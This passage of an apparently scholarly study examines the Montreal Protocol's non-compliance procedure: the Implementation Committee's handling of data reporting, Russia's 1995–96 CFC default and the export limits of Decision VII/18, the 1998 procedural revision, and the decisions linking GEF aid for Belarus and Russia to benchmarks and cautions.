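The threat worked with both countries, and nobody had to carry it out. But each country only had to produce a set of numbers, and stood to lose a great deal if it didn't. The two cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a threat would speed up replacing the equipment in a country's refrigerator factories, which takes years and a lot of money. They also don't show that the numbers were correct.

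Victor suspects that the Mauritanian case also served as a warning to other governments, though he calls this a hypothesis. He notes that deterrence is hard to measure because a penalty that nobody uses may be either worthless or fully effective.

Victor was also wary of extending the rule. Cutting aid puts no pressure on a country that receives none, and several such countries were late with their yearly reports. Cutting aid is also a crude way to treat a government that is trying in good faith. And if the Parties withheld the money too readily, some developing countries might leave the treaty and make CFCs outside it. As a modest next step, he suggested a similar condition for yearly data, with two or three years' grace.

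### Outsiders asking to keep their trade

The Committee also checked data from non-parties that wanted an exemption from the Article 4 trade ban. Victor reports that by August 1993 it had looked at data from 22 states and accepted the data from 13 as sufficient.

Some of the applicants belonged to the Protocol but had not ratified the 1990 London Amendment, so they were treated as non-parties for the chemicals it added. According to UNEP, the Committee accepted in 1994 that Poland and Turkey had complied during 1993. It required both to submit new data by 31 March 1995 to keep their exemption for another year.

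The nine refusals suggest that the Committee did not approve applications automatically. Victor took the reviews as a sign that the Parties were serious about the trade ban, though he added that it remained to be seen whether they would enforce it at their borders. Oddly, a country outside the treaty that sent no figures risked losing its trade in CFCs, while before the 1994 rule a member that sent none got only letters and perhaps an invitation.

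### What the Committee left alone

The Committee had the mandate to question whether the figures it received were true, but it never did. The Secretariat checked reports for anything unreasonable and raised any doubts privately with the country. No Party formally challenged another's figures. Outsiders could not easily check them, because the Secretariat treated production and trade data as confidential and published only totals for groups of chemicals.

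Governments had a reason to distort their figures, since the threshold of 0.3 kilograms per head determined who got aid. In 1995, five countries classed as developing were above it, and two of them got back under by correcting their data. Kuwait attributed its halon figure to a typographical error. Lebanon disputed the Secretariat's population estimate, which came from the United Nations, and submitted quite different estimates from the World Bank. A different population estimate can easily move a country across the threshold. For example, a hypothetical country that uses 1,000 ODP-tonnes is above it with three million people (0.33 kilograms each) and below it with four million (0.25).

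Either correction may have been honest. But in answering Lebanon, the Committee set a general rule that the Secretariat should use the best data available, but that the Party supplying the data "had the final word", in the words of UNEP's report. Some members had argued in 1994 for a safeguard against manipulation, and the Parties adopted a small one. A country could correct a past year's figures, but this would not change its classification for that year.

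Campaign groups might have asked harder questions. One environmental group asked informally to attend a Committee meeting in June 1995. The Committee refused, on the grounds that members might discuss confidential or sensitive information and would speak less frankly in front of an outsider. The annual Meeting of the Parties was much more open. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth both attended the one in December 1995, where eight non-governmental organisations spoke, according to UNEP.

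Victor doubts that the refusal made much difference at the time. The Committee's reports were public, and he found no sign that campaign groups were following them closely. The groups were weak in Russia and Ukraine, which were struggling to comply, and strongest in countries without that problem, such as Germany and the United States. Late statistics are also hard to campaign on. This weakens the case for publicity as a sanction, because a government on the Committee's list had few critics at home to embarrass it.

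Money owed to the Multilateral Fund was the one major obligation that never reached the Committee's agenda. Victor puts the arrears at 119 million dollars, 22 per cent of what governments had agreed to pay. The Fund's chairman gave the Parties a more favourable figure in December 1995, with about 85 per cent paid. Italy and Portugal were the only persistent defaulters among the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine owed half the arrears.

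No donor wanted to raise the matter, because a formal case might have forced the Parties to settle whether contributions were compulsory. Victor thinks the silence also helped, since the three post-Soviet countries might not have come forward about their CFCs if the Committee had also been pressing them for payment. Even so, a poor country could lose its aid for failing to report its data, while a rich country that withheld the aid faced no procedure. UNEP records that one delegate complained of this in Vienna in December 1995. He accepted that some countries could not afford to pay, but he wanted deliberate refusals to pay handled under the non-compliance procedure, as missing data was, and he asked the Parties to review the Committee's terms of reference "for the sake of fairness".

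## Russia's default and the decision of December 1995

Russia first warned the other Parties in October 1994, at their sixth Meeting, that it might miss the CFC deadline of 1 January 1996, as Werksman recounts. In May 1995, at a preparatory meeting in Nairobi, it circulated a joint statement with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, and said it hoped the Parties would grant some relief in December. Russia's prime minister sent the Parties a separate appeal on 26 May.

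The five countries wanted a five-year grace period and, according to Victor, meant to ask the Meeting of the Parties for it directly, but the request went to the Implementation Committee. In Geneva on 25 August 1995, the Committee decided to treat the statements and letters as self-submissions. Werksman calls this a bold step, because Russia had never described its statements that way. The label mattered because a country that makes a self-submission accepts its duty and explains why it will miss it, rather than asking the others to change that duty. Russia did not object, and it made its case at the Committee's sessions.

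Victor thinks the Committee was more likely than the Meeting to judge each case on its facts because it was less political. He may be right, although UNEP's attendance list for the session of 31 August shows that two of the five countries, Russia and Bulgaria, were members of the Committee. The 1992 rules barred them only from writing and adopting the recommendations on their own cases.

### The region's supplier

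Russia was by far the most important of the five. The Protocol's expert panel, which Werksman quotes, found that Russia accounted for over 60 per cent of the region's consumption of controlled substances and was the main supplier to at least 20 formerly communist countries. By Russia's own figures, factories on its territory had made 110,000 of the 125,000 tonnes the Soviet Union produced in 1990. Victor describes Russia as the only major CFC producer in the former Soviet Union. Its neighbours could keep buying as long as its plants ran, but some would run short if the plants stopped at once.

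On paper, Russia had kept within its limits through 1995. Its government admitted that this was due to an industrial slump rather than its environmental policies. Factories were making and using less of everything but had not switched to other chemicals. Werksman writes that in 1996 Russia would therefore have to hold back its industry, import expensive substitutes, or break the treaty.

Belarus, Bulgaria and Ukraine made the same admission in a second joint statement that August. Russia and three countries outside the treaty also signed it. The statement put their production and consumption at 90 per cent of the base-year level. That figure is probably a mistake, because it would mean they were already far over the limit, which was 25 per cent for CFCs.

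Some observers believed Russia was already in breach. Victor reports claims that it was ignoring the existing ban on halon consumption and supplying an illegal trade. Many people privately doubted its figures, but nobody could check them independently. Russia reported its full baseline data only after the self-submissions, when the Committee would not approve its plan without the data.

### Russia's legal arguments

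The Soviet Union had ratified the original Protocol, and Russia argued that as a successor it could not bear full responsibility for Soviet commitments. This argument was weak. Werksman explains that when a state breaks up, treaty duties attached to a territory normally pass to whichever state takes over that territory. Russia had also ratified the London Amendment in its own name, within a month of the Soviet Union's end in December 1991. And its delegate in Vienna said that Russia had fulfilled its obligations under the Protocol for five years, which suggests that Russia regarded the Soviet commitments as its own.

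The break-up of the Soviet Union caused one real legal difficulty. Deliveries between the former republics had become exports and imports, and Russia pointed out that it could not collect trade data from other countries, several of which had not joined the Protocol. This was a reason for late statistics, but it had little bearing on whether Russia had to stop making CFCs.

Russia's environment minister called the Soviet collapse "beyond doubt a case of force majeure". The law of treaties has two similar rules. One applies when a duty has become impossible to perform, and the other when the circumstances on which the parties based their consent have fundamentally changed in a way they did not foresee. Werksman found too much disagreement among judges and scholars to say whether either rule would excuse Russia.

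The dates weaken Russia's argument, though. The Parties fixed the 1996 deadline by consensus in Copenhagen in November 1992, eleven months after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, so Russia could hardly say that nobody foresaw the collapse. Closing the CFC plants would have been painful but not impossible. Werksman mentions that Hungary, another former Eastern Bloc country, was then invoking the same upheaval before the International Court of Justice to escape a treaty to build an environmentally damaging dam. The Court rejected the argument in 1997.

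Neither Russia nor the Committee pursued these points in detail. Werksman concludes that Russia raised them to win sympathy and make the other Parties uneasy, since it never tried to leave the treaty. Russia could have withdrawn after a period of notice, but it would then have risked losing the market for CFCs in developing countries, trade in some products containing CFCs, and the goodwill of the industrialised states on which its economy depended.

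Russia's third argument was about fairness. The 1992 climate convention allowed formerly communist countries "a certain degree of flexibility". They could choose their own baseline year and did not have to pay for developing countries' efforts. Russia wanted a similar status under the Protocol. Werksman accepts Russia's description of the newer treaties but not its conclusion, because a principle in one treaty does not by itself change another. Changing the Protocol would have required an amendment, which Russia never proposed.

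This was Russia's strongest argument on policy grounds. Russia had to pay into the Multilateral Fund, while Brazil, whose income per head was higher by some measures, could draw on it. By April 1996 Russia owed the Fund over $54 million. Werksman adds that while Russia was asking for the kind of help that poor countries received, it was lobbying to join the OECD, whose members were mostly rich.

### A grace period in all but name

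The draft decision that came with the second joint statement would have extended the deadline for ending CFC consumption to 2000, as long as a country did not exceed its 1994 level. The Parties had agreed on 2000 in London in 1990, before they chose an earlier deadline in Copenhagen, so these countries were in effect asking to return to the London timetable.

Schally, the Committee's president, replied that there was "no legal basis for the general exemption". On Russia, the Committee likewise noted that nothing in the Protocol or past decisions allowed an extension for a single Party. It left any such extension to the Meeting.

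The expert panel's working group on the formerly communist countries was more sympathetic. Its chair expected Russia to miss its deadline by up to four years if it received no financial help. The group recognised that doing nothing might end the use of CFCs sooner, because companies that depended on them would go out of business. But it feared that thousands of jobs would be lost across the region, and it thought that doing nothing would be inconsistent with the support other struggling Parties had received.

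In December the Meeting of the Parties referred to the "gradual achievement" of Russia's plan and asked for yearly reports against Russia's own schedule, which ran well beyond 1996, but it set no new deadline. Werksman concludes that the Parties effectively accepted a period of non-compliance without creating a precedent for extensions. A formal extension would have kept Russia in compliance until 2000 and left the Committee with no case. Because the Parties did not grant one, Russia would be in breach from the first day of 1996 and would have to keep explaining itself.

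The Parties were just as unwilling to make a small exception. Poland wanted an "essential use" exemption for 100 tonnes of CFC-12 to service refrigerators. According to UNEP, Poland warned that many thousands of people would otherwise have to throw theirs away. The United States thought there were technical alternatives. Poland then offered never to ask for an exemption after 1996, but Canada said that agreeing would set a bad precedent. The Parties rejected the request at the same session where they accepted Russia's gradual plan.

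### Two countries agree and one refuses

On 31 August the Committee had heard Poland, Bulgaria, Belarus and Ukraine separately, in a session of under three hours. Victor approves of its decision to split up their joint submission, and the countries did have quite different problems. Poland needed so little CFC-12 that it hoped to manage with recycled supplies from abroad. Bulgaria estimated that it would need about 500 tonnes a year from 1996 to 1998. One of the experts thought the quantities for servicing refrigerators were very high, and Bulgaria conceded that they could be much lower with aid. For both countries, the Committee asked only that the results for 1996 be watched.

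It wanted the other three to accept a common package, under which each would commit to a phase-out schedule, consult the Committee regularly, and limit its exports. The Committee reconvened in Vienna on 27 November to settle the terms.

Belarus and Ukraine agreed. Under UNEP's *Decision VII/17*, Belarus would export no controlled substances, new or recycled, to industrialised Parties outside the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), the loose association of former Soviet republics. Those Parties, in turn, were not to import from Belarus. The draft for Ukraine, which the Parties adopted as Decision VII/19, had the same terms. These promises cost the two countries little. Schally told the Meeting that neither produced controlled substances nor had any recycling facilities. (This was not quite right, because Ukraine's representative had told the Committee in August that his country made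 one of them, carbon tetrachloride.)

Russia had much more to lose from an export ban than its neighbours did. According to Victor, it planned to recover and recycle ozone-depleting substances and sell them abroad for hard currency. It also meant to keep exporting to developing countries, as the Protocol permitted. The Committee's draft stated that Russia "has agreed" to the same ban as its neighbours, although Russia had not agreed to it. The drafters put that paragraph and the next, on aid, in square brackets, which usually mark disputed text.

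Russia also complained that the Committee had "skirted around" the joint statements and left the Russian prime minister's appeal unanswered, according to UNEP's *Report of the Preparatory Meeting for the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995). Russia wanted the Parties to settle the status of the formerly communist countries before discussing compliance. Schally answered that the Committee had taken full account of the experts' report and had consulted the chairs of their working group. His recorded reply does not mention the appeal.

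### Decision VII/18, paragraph by paragraph

The Parties adopted UNEP's *Decision VII/18* on 7 December. It has nine paragraphs.

Paragraphs 1 and 2 recall how the case arose and confirm the Committee's choice to treat the statements as a self-submission. Paragraph 3 notes that Russia was in compliance in 1995 and that the Parties expected it not to be in 1996, when the Committee would have to return to the matter. The Parties made no finding of a breach, since the deadline was still three and a half weeks away. Paragraph 4 acknowledges Russia's "major efforts" to provide data, and paragraph 5 stresses that further action is urgent.

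Paragraph 6 lists four things on which Russia had promised more information:

- its political commitment to the phase-out plan
- how its plans for each industry fitted with the money, institutions and administration needed to carry them out
- the gradual achievement of the plan
- how it would enforce its measures, especially on trade

Under paragraph 7, Russia had until the end of January 1996 to send the details, and the Committee would meet to consider them in the first quarter of that year. The decision sets no other dates. It has no yearly ceilings of its own and no final date for CFCs.

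Paragraph 8 deals with exports, and paragraph 9 with aid. The Parties recommended that international assistance to Russia "should be considered". This was weaker than their decision on Belarus, which recommended the assistance outright. Russia had to report annually on its progress and on its trade with CIS members and developing countries. The aid had to be consistent with the Parties' decisions and the Committee's later recommendations. If questions arose about Russia's reports or actions, payment "should be contingent on the settlement of those problems with the Implementation Committee".

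That last condition gave the Committee more influence than its power to make recommendations. The Committee could object if it had any question about Russia's actions, without first finding a breach. The Parties did not control the GEF, which would provide the money, but it had already adopted a matching rule. Its representative told the Committee in August that a country had to be in compliance or have shown clearly how it would comply as soon as possible. The country also had to have ratified the London Amendment. Victor therefore doubts that any of the five self-submissions was entirely voluntary, and Werksman calls the promise of this money "a powerful backstop".

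### Where Russia could sell its CFCs

Paragraph 8 changed a good deal between the Committee's draft, which UNEP sent to the Parties, and the final text:

| Exports from Russia to | Committee's draft | Adopted decision |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialised Parties in the CIS | Not restricted | Expressly allowed |
| Other industrialised Parties | Banned, with a matching ban on imports | Not mentioned |
| Developing countries | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
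| Any Party, by resale through the CIS | Not mentioned | Russia must prevent it |

The Philippines introduced the changes at the closing session on behalf of China and the Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc. Malaysia said the aim was to stop the resale of Russian chemicals through third countries. The Parties had adopted the decisions on Belarus and Ukraine the day before, and the president would not reopen them, so Mauritius had the words "including Belarus and Ukraine" added. The United States, Colombia and Venezuela also supported the changes.

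Worry about smuggling was one reason for the limits, but there was also a commercial motive. The expert panel had just estimated the potential trade in CFCs and similar chemicals for developing countries' "basic domestic needs". If the developing countries that produced these chemicals supplied only their own markets, the rest would have to import about 70,000 tonnes from industrialised countries. To supply the whole developing world, the producers would have to double their output. Werksman describes some of the countries that wanted a wider ban as Russia's competitors in this market, and says they tried to cut Russia off from developing countries altogether.

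The decision does not clearly forbid any Russian exports. It "allows" Russia to sell controlled substances to industrialised Parties in the CIS, but Russia did not need permission for this, because the Protocol bans trade only with non-Parties. The sentence therefore makes sense only if it implies that some other exports are forbidden. Werksman takes these to be exports to industrialised countries outside the CIS.

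Victor and Werksman both note that the decision does not explicitly ban direct sales to developing countries. The reasoning above might imply such a ban, but paragraph 9 requires Russia to report its trade with these countries so that the Parties can check whether Russia is producing more for their needs than the Protocol permits. This requirement would be strange if all such trade were illegal.

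The amendment also removed a useful instruction to other industrialised countries not to import from Russia. Victor thought import controls might matter most, since Russia's own export controls were lax. He argued that the decision still gave other governments a justification for refusing Russian shipments. But unlike the decision on Belarus, it did not require them to do so.

### "By consensus", over Russia's objection

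Russia opposed paragraphs 8 and 9 at the meeting. Its delegate called them discriminatory and said that they amounted to sanctions. He read the indicative list of measures as a sequence in which the Parties should first offer assistance, then issue a caution, and only then suspend a country's rights. Russia was still waiting for the aid it had applied for, and nobody had proposed a caution, so he said the Parties were going straight to item C, the suspension of rights.

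The list sets no such order, and paragraph 9 did recommend considering aid. Russia was asking the Meeting to delete that whole paragraph, both the conditions and the recommendation. Werksman suggests better objections that Russia might have made. The Parties were restricting its trade before finding it in breach. The limits seemed to cover every controlled substance, including those Russia had never accepted because it had not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment. Russia was also required to prevent resales by companies in other countries, over which it had no authority.

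Russia asked for a vote. Brazil then asked the Secretariat a question, and the Secretariat replied that under the Parties' practice a decision with only one objector "would be carried by consensus", with the objection recorded in the report. Australia strongly supported this. The Parties adopted the text without a vote, and UNEP's report describes it as adopted "by consensus".

Russia's delegate said afterwards that the decision amounted to revising the Protocol and could lead to further non-compliance. His government had already reserved the right to draw "appropriate conclusions" about carrying out the treaty. The Meeting's president, Austrian environment minister Martin Bartenstein, assured Russia that the Parties understood its difficulties and said he trusted that the money would come soon.

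Werksman calls this rule "consensus minus one" and thinks it may matter more than anything in the decision. A body that deals with defaulters cannot work if each defaulter can veto its decisions. For decades, members of the GATT, the world trade agreement, could block rulings against themselves, and they had only just given up that power.

However, Werksman found only one earlier case, in 1994, when Japan reserved its position on giving the Multilateral Fund legal personality because it needed authorisation at home. That decision was technical and was not directed against Japan. If the parties had voted on the Russia decision, they would probably still have adopted it, since UNEP records no other delegation opposing it. But a vote would have shown how many governments preferred to abstain.

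### The legal basis for the export limits

Belarus and Ukraine had consented to their export limits, so the Parties needed no special power to record them. Russia's refusal raised the question of what authority the Parties had. Although the decision does not mention the indicative list, Werksman reasons that it must rest on item C of that list if it restricts Russia's trade at all. The Parties would then be treating Russia as a non-Party for a limited part of its trade.

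Werksman's reading concerns the decision's legal basis, not anyone's motives, so it is compatible with Victor's view that the list had no effect on what Parties did. Victor adds that Parties cited the list only when it suited them, and the drafting history fits this quite well. The Committee began with the terms it had agreed with Belarus and Ukraine, and the changes came from countries with a commercial interest in the result. At the closing session, Russia cited the list to argue for gentler treatment. Victor also wrote that the decision, depending on how one reads it, was the Parties' first use of substantial trade sanctions under the Protocol.

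Item C has a weakness as a legal basis because it refers to the conditions in treaty law, which require a material breach and unanimity among the other parties. Consensus minus one comes close to unanimity, since the only objector was Russia, the country concerned. A material breach is harder to show, because the same decision states that Russia was in compliance in 1995. Russia could not take the matter to the World Trade Organization because it was not yet a member, which Victor thought fortunate for those who wanted to put pressure on Russia.

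Werksman found Russia's anger out of proportion to the trade it stood to lose, and he expected GEF projects to help Russia more than such loosely worded limits would hurt it. Russia's next steps fit this view. On 26 February 1996 its environment minister wrote to the Secretariat that the government was restricting exports to developing countries, which the decision had not clearly required. It was also using export licences to try to stop CIS countries from reselling Russian chemicals.

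## The 1998 revision and the standard form of decision

When the Parties limited Russia's exports in December 1995, they also agreed to consider a much broader rule by 1997. Under it, a country could trade in controlled chemicals only if it had reported its data and shown that it complied with the treaty. Canada first proposed a version of this rule as an amendment, then argued in *Follow-up to the Canadian Proposed Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a paper circulated by UNEP, that an ordinary decision would be enough. Article 8 already let the Parties approve procedures for the "treatment of Parties found to be in non-compliance", and they had used that power in 1990 and 1992 without amending the treaty.

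Canada wanted the Parties to treat a country with a "persistent pattern of non-compliance" as a non-Party under Article 4, but only for the chemical concerned. The pattern would have to involve the limits, the reporting needed to check them, or the ban on trade with non-Parties. Because the consequence was serious, the Meeting of the Parties would need either consensus minus one or a qualified majority, such as two-thirds, to impose it. Canada also wanted countries to be able to regain their treatment as Parties quickly, so the Implementation Committee could provisionally declare that a country had returned to compliance, and the country could call a special session to present its evidence.

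By September 1997 Canada accepted that the Parties would not settle this that year, and it proposed a review instead. According to UNEP's *Report of the Sixteenth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1997), one delegate asked that the review leave the indicative list of measures alone. The Parties granted this request in UNEP's *Decision IX/35*. They asked fourteen governments to consider how repeated major breaches could trigger measures under the list, but did not let them review the list itself. Half of the fourteen were developing countries, and Russia, which was in breach at the time, was also a member.

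### What changed in the text

The group met in July and November 1998, with Széll and Bishnunarine Tulsie of Saint Lucia as co-chairs. It found that the 1992 procedure worked satisfactorily. In UNEP's *Decision X/10*, the Parties changed four of its sixteen paragraphs:

| Paragraph | 1992 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, complaints by another Party | The accused country has three months to reply, or longer if circumstances require. The Secretariat has no deadline for passing on the file. | The time to reply is the same, but the Secretariat sends a reminder after three months. It must pass on the file within six months of receiving the complaint, with or without a reply. |
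| 3, possible breaches that the Secretariat notices | The Secretariat informs the Committee. | The Committee must also consider the matter "as soon as practicable". |
| 5, membership | Ten Parties serve two-year terms, with one immediate re-election. | Members must also name their representative within two months and try to keep the same representation for the full term. After two terms in a row, a Party must stay off the Committee for a year. |
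| 7, the Committee's tasks | Fact-finding is not an express task. | The Committee must identify the facts and possible causes of each case, "as best it can", and make recommendations. |

Under the old paragraph 2, a country could delay a case by asking for more time or not answering. Now, if the Secretariat receives a complaint on 1 March, the file reaches the Committee by 1 September. If the Meeting of the Parties opens on 23 November, the Committee has about six weeks to consider the case and issue its report.

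The six-month limit applies only to complaints by other Parties, though. When the Secretariat itself asks a country for an explanation, the "longer period" for replying still has no limit. Complaints by other Parties had also played little part by 1998, when the Secretariat observed in UNEP's *Review of the Non-Compliance Procedure of the Montreal Protocol* that in the existing cases the Parties had in essence "accused themselves".

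The change to paragraph 3 closed a gap that Australia had pointed out in UNEP's *Submission of Australia to the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1998). The earlier text required the Committee to take up complaints and self-submissions as soon as practicable, but set no such requirement for cases that the Secretariat raised. Australia also complained that the information in the Secretariat's annual reports was likely to be at least two years old, which the revision did not address.

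The Parties adopted the new rules on representatives because continuity on the Committee was poor. The experts wanted each member to send "the same individual" throughout its term, but the Parties settled for the vaguer "such representation". Three of the ten members missed the Committee's session on 16 November 1998, a week before the Meeting that adopted the change.

Széll called the new task in paragraph 7 the most substantial change, according to UNEP's *Report of The 18th Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group*. Australia had asked for much more. It regarded non-compliance as a question of fact rather than politics, and wanted the Committee to determine it formally. The experts' first draft required the Committee to "determine" the facts and possible causes. UNEP's *Report on the Work of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1998) records that the group changed the word to "identify" because one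 expert objected that determining them was for the Meeting of the Parties. The Parties then added "as best it can".

The reference to causes had wide support because the right recommendation depends on them. Russia had asked for criteria to separate wilful breaches from those a government could not avoid without outside help. The group expected such criteria to develop over time and did not write any.

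### Stronger proposals that failed

The Secretariat had told the experts that effective control was "hardly feasible on the basis of State party reports alone" and suggested using information from campaign groups, private individuals and on-site inspections. Australia also wanted the Committee to act on information from any source. Some experts answered that conflicting information would make it harder to agree on recommendations, and that a country might reject a recommendation based on evidence it did not accept. The group would not even let the Multilateral Fund's secretariat, or the agencies that carried out its projects, bring cases to the Committee. Some members thought these bodies were well placed to spot problems, and they probably were, since they worked with the ozone offices that compiled the figures.

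Another proposal would have extended to yearly data the rule that had worked on Mauritania, under which a developing country could lose its Article 5 status for failing to report baseline data. Victor had suggested something similar two years earlier. The experts replied that the indicative list already implicitly covered loss of status, so it would be inappropriate for them to make proposals on it.

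Peru wanted penalties proportionate to the fault and a rule that the Meeting must take some decision on every case. It asked what would be "the point of triggering the entire non-compliance procedure" if the Meeting took no decision. The group thought it unwise to prescribe what the Meeting should do, and wanted to leave the Committee free to fit its response to the case. Peru also raised the possibility of appeals against the Meeting's decisions, but nobody supported creating them.

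Australia was concerned that a country in breach could block consensus, and wanted the text to mention a majority vote as a fallback. The experts dropped the idea because the ordinary rules of procedure already provided for voting.

### Persistent non-compliance

Canada's proposal to treat persistent offenders as non-Parties led to a long argument. Some experts said it concerned the indicative list and was therefore outside the group's mandate. Others replied that the list already included suspension of rights, so it would not need revision. Some thought the group should not discuss persistent non-compliance at all, because the concept appeared nowhere in the Protocol or the procedure.

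The sponsor then proposed a milder text without the trade penalty. Instead, the Committee's recommendations would reflect how seriously the Parties viewed a country's "disregard" for their decisions. One expert still found this unbalanced, since late delivery of technology might be to blame. The final version does not mention disregard. Where there is a persistent pattern of non-compliance, the Committee "should report and make appropriate recommendations" with a view to protecting the integrity of the Protocol. It should take into account the circumstances, the country's progress and the help it has received.

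The Parties put this passage in Decision X/10 rather than in the procedure itself. The passage does not define a persistent pattern or attach any consequence to one. The Committee could already make recommendations on any case, so it gained almost no power.

But the experts were right that a country may need several years to return to compliance without being in wilful, persistent non-compliance. Counting the years in breach would treat a country carrying out a recovery plan the same as one that ignored the rules. A fairer test is whether the country is keeping to its plan, and the Parties applied that test in the individual cases they decided at the same Meeting.

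### The decision on Belarus, clause by clause

The Tenth Meeting of the Parties, held in Cairo on 23 and 24 November 1998, adopted nine decisions on individual countries, all of them formerly communist. Peter Acquah of Ghana, the Committee's president, said the Committee had decided to "demand benchmarks and monitorable indicators" from Parties in breach because the first limit for developing countries was due in July 1999. He said the Committee's two sessions that year had "marked a watershed", according to UNEP's *Report of the 10th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1998).

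UNEP's *Decision X/21*, on Belarus, is a good example of the new form. It begins by finding that Belarus "was in non-compliance" in 1996. Belarus had reported consuming 599.7 ODP-tonnes of CFCs, halons and other chemicals that year, when its limit was zero, and none of this was for exempted essential uses. In Russia's case in 1995, the Parties had only said that they expected a breach. The finding about Belarus was hard to dispute because it rested entirely on Belarus's own figures.

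In July the Committee had asked Belarus for a phase-out plan "with specific benchmarks", and Belarus had not provided one. But on 16 November its delegate told the Committee that three days earlier the Cabinet of Ministers had adopted a resolution committing the country to end consumption by 1 January 2000. Belarus warned that it might have difficulty with refrigeration in agriculture. In the decision, the Parties noted the commitment but did not approve it as a new deadline, so Belarus's legal limit remained zero throughout.

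The plan contained little more than a single date and a possible exception. It was also hard to reconcile with Belarus's own forecast, recorded in the same decision, that it would remain in breach "through at least the year 2000". The Parties nevertheless made the plan the standard for judging Belarus. Belarus should "be treated in the same manner as a Party in good standing" to the degree that it was meeting its commitments and its yearly data showed falling imports and consumption.

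Neither the procedure nor the indicative list uses the term "good standing". Its meaning here comes from the next sentence, under which Belarus "should continue to receive international assistance" under item A of the list. A country in breach is not in good standing, so the Parties agreed only to treat Belarus as if it were. If Belarus missed its date or its imports rose, it would no longer meet the terms on which the Parties had recommended aid.

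The caution under item B comes next. If Belarus fails to meet its commitments on time, the Parties "shall consider measures, consistent with item C". These "could include the possibility of actions that may be available under Article 4". The aim would be to cut off the supply of the CFCs and halons in question and ensure that "exporting Parties are not contributing to a continuing situation of non-compliance".

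The heavily hedged language obliges the Parties only to consider a measure. But the measure would work well against an importing country. Since Belarus made no controlled chemicals, its consumption would fall to the level the treaty required if exporters stopped selling to it. The measure was weak because it relied on exporters, and Russia, the region's main supplier, was itself in breach.

The threat closely resembles Canada's proposal to apply Article 4 to a member for the chemical it had failed to control. The experts had not accepted the proposal as a general rule, but the Parties were willing to mention it as a possibility in a particular case.

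The Ozone Secretariat's published text of the decision on Russia contains the same good-standing clause and recommendation of aid, along with a caution. Alexandre Solovianov, a senior Russian environmental official who had taken part in the expert group, presided over the Cairo Meeting when the Parties cautioned his country.

### Why help and threat went together

The good-standing clause fitted the GEF's own conditions for aid. The GEF had a reason to keep paying when a decision noted a country's plan with deadlines and recommended aid, and a reason to stop if the yearly check showed that the country had fallen behind.

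Issuing the caution in advance also saved time. If a country missed a benchmark for 1999, its figures would be due by the end of September 2000, and the Parties could respond at their Meeting late that year. With the caution already in place, they could consider suspending the country's rights at that Meeting, instead of issuing a caution and waiting until late 2001. A country could also no longer object, as Russia had in 1995, that the Parties were skipping the caution and going straight to item C.

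The combination probably made agreement easier too. In Cairo, one delegate urged the Parties to help countries meet their obligations rather than punish them, while Canada and Australia had been pressing for firmer consequences. A decision that offered aid at once and threatened penalties later gave each side part of what it wanted. But a country with an easy plan could exceed its legal limit for years and still keep its aid, so much depended on how closely the Committee examined the plan.

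### What happened when Russia missed its benchmarks

The Parties have decided many cases since 1998, so Russia's record cannot show whether they have ever carried out an item C threat. It does show how they treated one country that failed to comply after a caution.

Russia missed its 1999 and 2000 benchmarks for both production and consumption of the Annex A chemicals. In UNEP's *Decision XIV/35* of 2002, the Parties noted these failures, but they also noted "with appreciation" that Russia's data for 2001 confirmed a complete phase-out, and they commended its efforts. By then a ban on supplies would have had nothing left to stop. The threat of a ban has this weakness in general, because figures arrive late and a country may have returned to compliance before the Parties can respond.

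Russia breached the treaty again in 2009, when it exported 70.2 tonnes of HCFCs to a state that had not joined the relevant amendments, which Article 4 forbids. After Russia introduced regulatory and administrative measures to ensure compliance, the Parties concluded in UNEP's *Decision XXIII/27* that "no further action is necessary".

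## Phase-out in Russia and the other economies in transition, from 1996

Russia was in breach of the CFC deadline from 1 January 1996, but its consumption had already fallen sharply. According to the GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2009), Russia consumed about 49,000 ODP-tonnes of ozone-depleting substances in 1992, nearly half of it in spray cans. In 1996 it consumed 13,827 ODP-tonnes, about 72 per cent less, made up of 12,359 of CFCs, 926 of halons and 542 of carbon tetrachloride. The first foreign-funded projects were only just starting at that point.

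CFC use had fallen because of the industrial slump that Russia had admitted to in 1995. Factories would need more CFCs as soon as business improved, and Russian plants could still make them.

### Aid in instalments

The GEF planned its Russian projects in three tranches, each with its own conditions, as Werksman describes. The first was a grant of $8.6 million, and the enterprise that received it added $5.6 million. The money paid for a switch from CFCs to hydrocarbon propellants in spray cans, which would remove 10.5 per cent of Russia's 1992 CFC consumption.

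The GEF's council approved this first step in May 1995, before the Implementation Committee had taken up Russia's case. It did so on the understanding that Russia would present a phase-out programme to the other Parties and explain what it would do about its unpaid contributions to the Multilateral Fund. The council then stopped approving further ozone projects. This first interruption of Russia's aid was mainly over its unpaid contributions rather than its CFCs. Developing countries feared that the formerly communist states would use up the GEF's money while paying nothing into the Multilateral Fund, which was meant for developing countries.

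After the Parties' decision of December 1995, the council asked the Committee for its opinion before proceeding. The Committee recommended speeding up the projects already proposed, but wanted the GEF to judge later ones based on further information from Russia. The council approved the second tranche on those terms. Before the money could be released, the Ozone Secretariat had to confirm that Russia had satisfactorily answered the Committee's questions.

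A committee that could only make recommendations had thus gained influence over millions of dollars. *Enforcing International Law* (Victor, 2000) describes it as the GEF's agent and argues that only this power enabled it to get Russia's data and, eventually, a plan it could verify. Victor also mentions that Western governments unofficially threatened sanctions if Russia and others undermined the treaty. The effect of this threat is hard to separate from that of the offer of money, because both were made at the same time.

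The condition on the second tranche concerned information rather than the quantity of CFCs, so Russia could meet it while still far above its limit. This was probably the only kind of condition that could have worked, because if the GEF had demanded full compliance first, it would have cut off the projects meant to achieve it.

### The decisions of 1996 and 1997

In UNEP's *Decision VIII/25* of 1996, the Parties found for the first time that Russia was in non-compliance. They noted "considerable progress" but kept the aid conditional on Russia settling any problems with the Committee. Russia was to use its recycling facilities as fully as possible and reduce its production of new CFCs accordingly. It promised to report its 1996 trade by February 1997 in unusual detail, including the supplier, the recipient, the conditions of delivery, and whether the chemicals were new or recycled.

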